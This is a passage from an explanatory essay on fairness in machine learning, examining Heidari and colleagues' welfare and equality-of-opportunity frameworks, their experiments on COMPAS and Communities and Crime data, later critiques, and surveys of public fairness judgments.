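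The first experiment compared five standard classifiers on the COMPAS data: logistic regression, a neural network, AdaBoost, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. Welfare and the Atkinson index ranked them identically. Heidari and colleagues expected this because the average benefits were fairly similar, from 0.89 to 0.97. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about cases like A and D, which are the reason for preferring welfare to equality.

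They then trained models with higher and higher floors.

| As τ rises | COMPAS (yes or no) | Communities and Crime (numbers) |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of benefits | Falls | Falls |
| Group gap in unfavourable errors | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 |
| Group gap in favourable errors | Falls to 0 | Falls, but not to 0 |
| Group gap in average prediction | Falls to 0 | Falls, then climbs back |
| Average violation of individual fairness | Falls to 0 | Falls, then climbs back |
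| Accuracy | Falls | Falls |

A smaller α made inequality fall faster but reduced accuracy more. In the COMPAS model, being male at first counted against a defendant, but it counted in the defendant's favour when the floor was high.

The results look better than they are. On COMPAS, the gaps disappear because the model ends up giving almost everyone the same prediction, that they will not reoffend, which is no help to a judge. On Communities and Crime, high floors work mainly by adding a large constant to every prediction, much as in the proposition, so the gap in average predictions returns.

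The constant also helps explain the fall in inequality. The Atkinson index measures inequality relative to the average. If two people have benefits of 0.5 and 1.5, the index is 0.067 (with β = 0.5). If both get 0.5 more, the index falls to 0.029, although the gap between them is still 1. A welfare floor can therefore lower measured inequality without narrowing the gaps between people's benefits.

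### People left out, and later work

In the paper, the person choosing behind the veil of ignorance can only turn out to be someone the model scores. But a court's decisions also affect potential victims of crime and the taxpayers who pay for prisons. A chooser who might be any of these people would not want a model that releases everyone.

The paper contrasts its measure with an earlier one called immediate utility, which weighs the crimes that a decision rule prevents against the cost of detention. Releasing a high-risk defendant may be good for the defendant and bad for society, and Heidari and colleagues say they mean to measure only the effect on the defendant. Everyone else's interests can then enter through accuracy, which the training procedure still maximises. This clarifies the measure's purpose, but whoever sets τ must still balance defendants against victims, and does so without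 a veil of ignorance.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the paper the most similar to his own but rejects this division of labour. He treats each person's prediction loss as the harm they suffer, and minimises a combination of these losses instead of constraining an accurate model. Adjusting a single parameter moves the result from the lowest total loss (the utilitarian goal) to the smallest loss for the worst-off person (the Rawlsian goal). In his experiments, more complex models could improve both. Giving everybody the highest prediction is no longer automatically best, because a wrong prediction in someone's favour can also count as a loss. Treating such an error as harm is plausible for a loan the borrower can't repay, but less so for a lenient risk score.

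Another problem is that the welfare measure can level down too when it is applied separately to several models that make decisions about the same people. Suppose two models each decide about the same two people, and each can either give both 0.9 or give one 0.2 and the other 1.8. With α = 0.5, the equal option scores 0.949 and the unequal one 0.894, so both models use the equal option and each person gets 1.8 in total. If each model had favoured a different person, both people would have had 2.0. Rawls meant his principles for the main institutions of a society taken together, not for single decisions.

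Researchers continue to use welfare functions in machine learning. *Welfare-Centric Clustering* (2025) cites the paper and applies the idea to clustering data. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies how generative AI tools should respond to users and when they should ask a question first. It uses a similar one-parameter family, with the plain average at one end and maximin at the other. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (2026) drops the assumption that a correct prediction is worth the same to everyone. It uses an auction to find out how much each user values one, then trains the classifier to maximise the average benefit from accurate predictions.

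## What does each definition of fairness assume people deserve?

The NeurIPS paper's welfare measure assumes that the true label shows what a person ought to get. In *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, Heidari and colleagues examine that assumption and look for similar ones behind the group definitions. They argue that statistical parity, equality of odds, equal accuracy and predictive value parity are all versions of equality of opportunity that differ in what they assume people deserve.

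### Circumstance, effort and advantage

Equality of opportunity permits unequal outcomes as long as they come from things people can be held responsible for. The formal version only requires an employer to ignore sex and set the same educational requirement for everybody, even if prejudice has kept many women out of higher education. Heidari and colleagues work with stronger versions, under which it also matters how people got their qualifications.

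Economists who model equality of opportunity divide the facts about a person into circumstance and effort. Circumstance is whatever the person is not accountable for, such as the family they were born into. Effort is everything else, which may include talent as well as hard work. In these models, a policy is fair if outcomes depend only on effort.

To apply this to machine learning, Heidari and colleagues treat the model as the policy, and features such as race or postcode as circumstance. In place of effort they put effort-based utility, d, which is what a person should receive given only the factors they are accountable for. Actual utility, a, is what the person does receive. The difference is their advantage:

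u = a − d.

Suppose an employee's education and experience merit a salary of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model sets it at 0.7. The employee has an advantage of 0.1. Nearly every model makes errors that give people advantages or disadvantages. A model is fair if equally deserving people have the same chances of each, whatever their circumstances.

The Rawlsian version counts two people as equally deserving if they have the same d. For every d and any two groups z and z′, it requires

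P(U ≤ u | Z = z, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | Z = z′, D = d).

The luck egalitarian version comes from the economist John Roemer and compares people by their rank within their own group. If girls have less access to schooling, women as a group will have fewer years of it, and Roemer holds that no individual woman is accountable for that.

In the paper's example, years of education count as effort and gender as circumstance. Alice has 5 years, Anna 3, Bob 5 and Ben 7. The Rawlsian version gives Alice the same job prospects as Bob, because they have equally many years. The luck egalitarian version gives her the same prospects as Ben, because each has the most education in their group. Under this second version, Bob may get a worse job than Alice despite having as much education. That is reasonable if the men had better access to education. But the method attributes the whole difference between the groups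 to circumstance, so Bob also loses out if Ben just worked harder than everyone else.

### The assumptions behind four definitions

| Definition | What a person deserves (D) | What a person gets (A) | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone | Predicted label | Rawlsian |
| Equality of odds | True label | Predicted label | Rawlsian |
| Equal accuracy | The same for everyone | Squared error of the prediction | Rawlsian |
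| Predictive value parity | Predicted label | True label | Luck egalitarian |

In the proof for equality of odds, people with the same true label y have advantage Ŷ − y, the prediction minus a constant. Among these people, the advantage therefore has the same distribution in every group exactly when the prediction does, which is the condition for equality of odds.

In the lending example, 20% of the repayers in each group deserve a loan and don't get one, and 20% of the non-repayers get one they don't deserve. This is fair if only repayment determines who deserves a loan. Heidari and colleagues warn that true labels can reflect past injustice. An applicant who would default only because discrimination has kept their wages low still counts as undeserving.

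The proof assumes only that people with the same true label deserve the same. Equality of odds would still follow if non-repayers deserved loans and repayers did not, because it does not compare the two. Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, note that d is constant among the people compared, so subtracting it makes no difference. The mapping therefore shows whom each definition treats as equals, but not how much they should get.

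Statistical parity assumes that everyone is equally deserving. The paper illustrates this with an invasive medical examination, which benefits patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. The example is a poor one because these patients gain from a correct prediction, not a positive one. If everyone is equally deserving, the Rawlsian condition in that case amounts to equal accuracy.

Heidari and colleagues see a fundamental ethical problem in equal accuracy because it doesn't distinguish errors that help people from errors that harm them.

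### Predictive value parity and the trouble with ranks

Predictive value parity reverses the roles of the true and predicted labels. It assumes that people deserve their predicted label and receive their true label. Heidari and colleagues describe a case that fits this assumption. Students on an online course face a hard oral exam, and anyone who fails must wait a year to retake it. Software predicts from their study habits whether they would pass, to help them decide when to take it. Students benefit from passing, not from the prediction itself, and they are responsible for how they studied. Fairness then requires that students with a "pass" prediction be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

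Loans and bail are different because applicants and defendants care about the decision that follows from the prediction. Under this framework, the standard Northpointe defended is a poor fit for COMPAS. ProPublica's fits better, provided that recorded reoffending is a good measure of what defendants deserve.

The proof for predictive value parity is also weaker. The Rawlsian version doesn't let what people deserve depend on the model, so Heidari and colleagues use the luck egalitarian one. They reason that a yes-or-no prediction produces only two ranks, so people with the same rank have the same predicted label.

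But Roemer's ranks are percentiles within a group. The lender approves 50% of group A and 32% of group B, so someone at the 60th percentile is approved in A and refused in B. The approved person has an advantage of 0 if they repay and −1 if they don't, while the refused person has an advantage of 1 if they would have repaid and 0 if not. These prospects are equal only if everyone approved in A repays and nobody refused in B would have repaid, a far stricter condition than predictive value parity.

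The proof works if both groups have the same approval rate. It also works if "rank" means the predicted label, but that removes the adjustment for differences between groups, which was the reason for using ranks.

### The impossibility results as moral conflicts

Heidari and colleagues use the mapping to reinterpret the proofs that a model cannot satisfy every definition. Equality of odds treats people with the same outcome as equally deserving, while predictive value parity treats people with the same prediction as equally deserving. In most settings at most one of these assumptions is acceptable, so Heidari and colleagues see little moral reason to demand both definitions.

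This gives a lender or a court a way to choose, which the theorems do not. But it helps only if equality of opportunity is the reason for wanting the definition. The conflict remains for a judge who wants a risk score to mean the same thing for every defendant in order to rely on it, not because she believes defendants deserve their scores.

### A measure based on the worst-off group

When predictions are numbers, there are infinitely many ranks, and usually no single model is best at all of them. Heidari and colleagues follow one of Roemer's suggestions and average over the ranks. They apply maximin to groups, scoring each model by the average utility of the group that fares worst and choosing the highest-scoring model whose error stays below a cap. But because this score averages over ranks, it doesn't depend on whether a group's gains go to its most or least deserving members.

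They tried the measure on the Communities and Crime data. With y as the actual value and ŷ as the predicted one, both higher for less crime, they assumed these utilities:

- Majority-white communities: u = 1 + 0.5ŷy − 0.5ŷ
- Other communities: u = 1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ − y

Heidari and colleagues' baseline was a simplified form of their own welfare method, which raises the average prediction as far as the error cap allows. It quickly closed the gaps between the groups in over- and underprediction, but left the worst-off group with much lower utility than the new method did. They conclude that using the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating" consequences for a disadvantaged group.

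The experiment can't support so strong a conclusion. The new method maximises the quantity they use to compare it with the baseline, and they say that the utility functions are "made up for illustration purposes only". These functions also have the strange consequence that, when predictions are accurate, majority-white communities are the worst-off group. Their utility is then at most 1, while every other community's is at least 1. If the model correctly predicts 0.8 for two communities, for example, the majority-white one has a utility of 0.92 and the other 3.72. A higher prediction never helps the majority-white group, so a baseline that raises predictions was bound to do badly. The result is therefore weak evidence about the communities that the paper treats as the protected group.

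### Later versions and an objection

Loi and Heidari, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Herlitz to replace its two versions with a single principle. Their *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* (2023) requires that people with an equal moral claim have the same expected benefit, whatever socially important group they belong to. The claim can rest on need or contribution as well as responsibility. The principle doesn't use ranks, so it avoids the percentile problem. It yields equality of odds if the decision is the benefit and the true label is the claim, and predictive value parity if the two are swapped.

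An example of the first case is easy to find. A city gives cash to children who would otherwise leave school. The cash is the benefit, and being about to leave is the claim to it. For the second, Loi and colleagues imagine a company that advises amateur drivers whether to race. They have to assume that only survival matters and that drivers who ignore a warning have no claim to survive, a moral theory they admit is somewhat unusual. If the best available example is this contrived, fairness in this sense probably seldom requires predictive value parity. Loi and colleagues also concede that the conditions for either definition may rarely hold in practice.

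Baumann and Heitz turn the principle into a procedure for practitioners:

1. Decide what the benefit is.
2. Decide which groups to compare.
3. Decide what, if anything, justifies unequal benefits.
4. Look up the matching definition.
5. Find the most useful decision rule that satisfies it, fully or in part.

They add statistical parity, which applies when nothing justifies inequality. They also allow for cases where only some people's treatment matters morally.

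Their worked example uses the COMPAS data. They treat release as the benefit and not reoffending as what gives a defendant a claim to it. They judge that only the wrongful detention of people who would not reoffend raises a question of fairness, so the matching definition is equal false positive rates. Without a fairness condition, their model would detain 35% of the black defendants who would not reoffend and 21% of the white ones. Requiring equal rates brings both to 30% and lowers accuracy only from 66.8% to 66.2%. Much of the equality comes from detaining more white defendants who would not reoffend, and the procedure does nothing to prevent this levelling down.

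Other researchers object that the FAT* paper conflates predictions with decisions. *From fair predictions to just decisions* (2022) reserves "fairness" for predictions, whose errors should not vary systematically with people's characteristics, and "justice" for the rule that allocates loans or jail terms. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may have a just rule but an unfair algorithm, if the algorithm underestimates women's likelihood of repaying. On this view, there is little moral debate to be had about predictions. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, make the same distinction but apply fairness to decisions. They argue that a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it, so the modeller should supply accurate probabilities and the decision-maker should ensure fairness.

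Both are right that a predicted label is different from what a person gets; a lender, for example, also sets the interest rate and the cut-off. But this objection affects the paper's formulas more than its main idea, and Loi and colleagues already write their principle in terms of decisions. Whoever designs the rule must still say who has the stronger claim.

### What do lay people think?

In two further studies, Krause and Heidari helped to put such questions to members of the public, recruited through Amazon's crowdworking platform Mechanical Turk.

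Srivastava and colleagues showed each participant up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, participants saw the race and gender of ten people, what each algorithm predicted about them and what was true. They then picked the more discriminatory algorithm. An active learning method, which Krause had developed with Daniel Golovin and Debajyoti Ray, used the participant's earlier answers to choose the next pair from 9,262 possibilities. In simulations, choosing pairs at random took at least 600 questions to identify the definition a participant was following, while the adaptive method took about 20.

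Statistical parity best matched the answers of 80% of the 100 participants in the crime prediction scenario and 73% of the 100 in the skin cancer scenario. No other definition was the best match for more than 4% in either. The researchers had expected people to favour equal error rates for crime prediction and equal accuracy for skin cancer.

Statistical parity is also the easiest definition to check by eye, since it ignores the true labels. To test whether this explained the result, the researchers showed 20 people per scenario the disparities under each definition. Statistical parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 for crime, but only 9 of the 20 for cancer, so the cancer result is less secure. Both algorithms in each pair had equal accuracy, so the tests did not measure how much accuracy people would give up for parity. In a separate survey, participants gave accuracy more weight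 when the stakes were higher. The sample was young and 74% liberal, compared with 33% of the US population.

Later results conflict. *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement* (2024) reports that Harrison and colleagues surveyed 502 Mechanical Turk workers in 2020 and found a preference for equal opportunity, which in machine learning usually means equal true positive rates. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024) reports that when Cheng and colleagues interviewed social workers and parents about predicting child maltreatment, they slightly preferred equality of odds to statistical parity.

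People's judgments of fairness seem to depend on both the setting and who is judging. In *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, Hannan, Chen and Joseph (2021) asked 747 people to choose who should receive various services. Respondents considered a person's upbringing relevant to affordable housing but not to COVID medication, and their choices differed by political party. Srivastava and colleagues found no significant differences between demographic groups. But in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2020) found that political views and personal experience affected how 329 people judged the use of particular facts in bail decisions.

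Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, estimated what people think defendants deserve and built a definition of fairness from that, rather than asking people to choose among existing definitions. Each of 90 participants answered 55 questions about defendants adapted from the COMPAS data: five on which attributes may affect a decision, 25 on which of two defendants deserved more leniency, and 25 on which would benefit more from the algorithm's decision.

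A felony charge (average weight −0.46) counted against leniency about as much as actually reoffending (−0.41). Prior convictions (−0.25) and being male (−0.19) also counted against a defendant, while being under 25 (+0.13) or non-white (+0.11) counted in their favour. Of these factors, equality of odds considers only reoffending. The answers were not fully consistent, since most participants had said that race and gender should not affect the decision.

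They are also hard to reconcile with the 2019 study. If people favour statistical parity because they think everyone is equally deserving, as the FAT* mapping suggests, they should not think that reoffending affects how much leniency a defendant deserves. Either the form of the question changed people's answers, or they chose statistical parity for some other reason.

Yaghini and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept and do not want a majority of crowdworkers to settle such questions. The participants were mostly white and liberal, and the method assumes that each attribute simply adds to or subtracts from what a defendant deserves. The researchers also told participants whether each defendant would go on to reoffend. Some objected that nobody knows this when the decision is made, so neither defendant should get preferential treatment.
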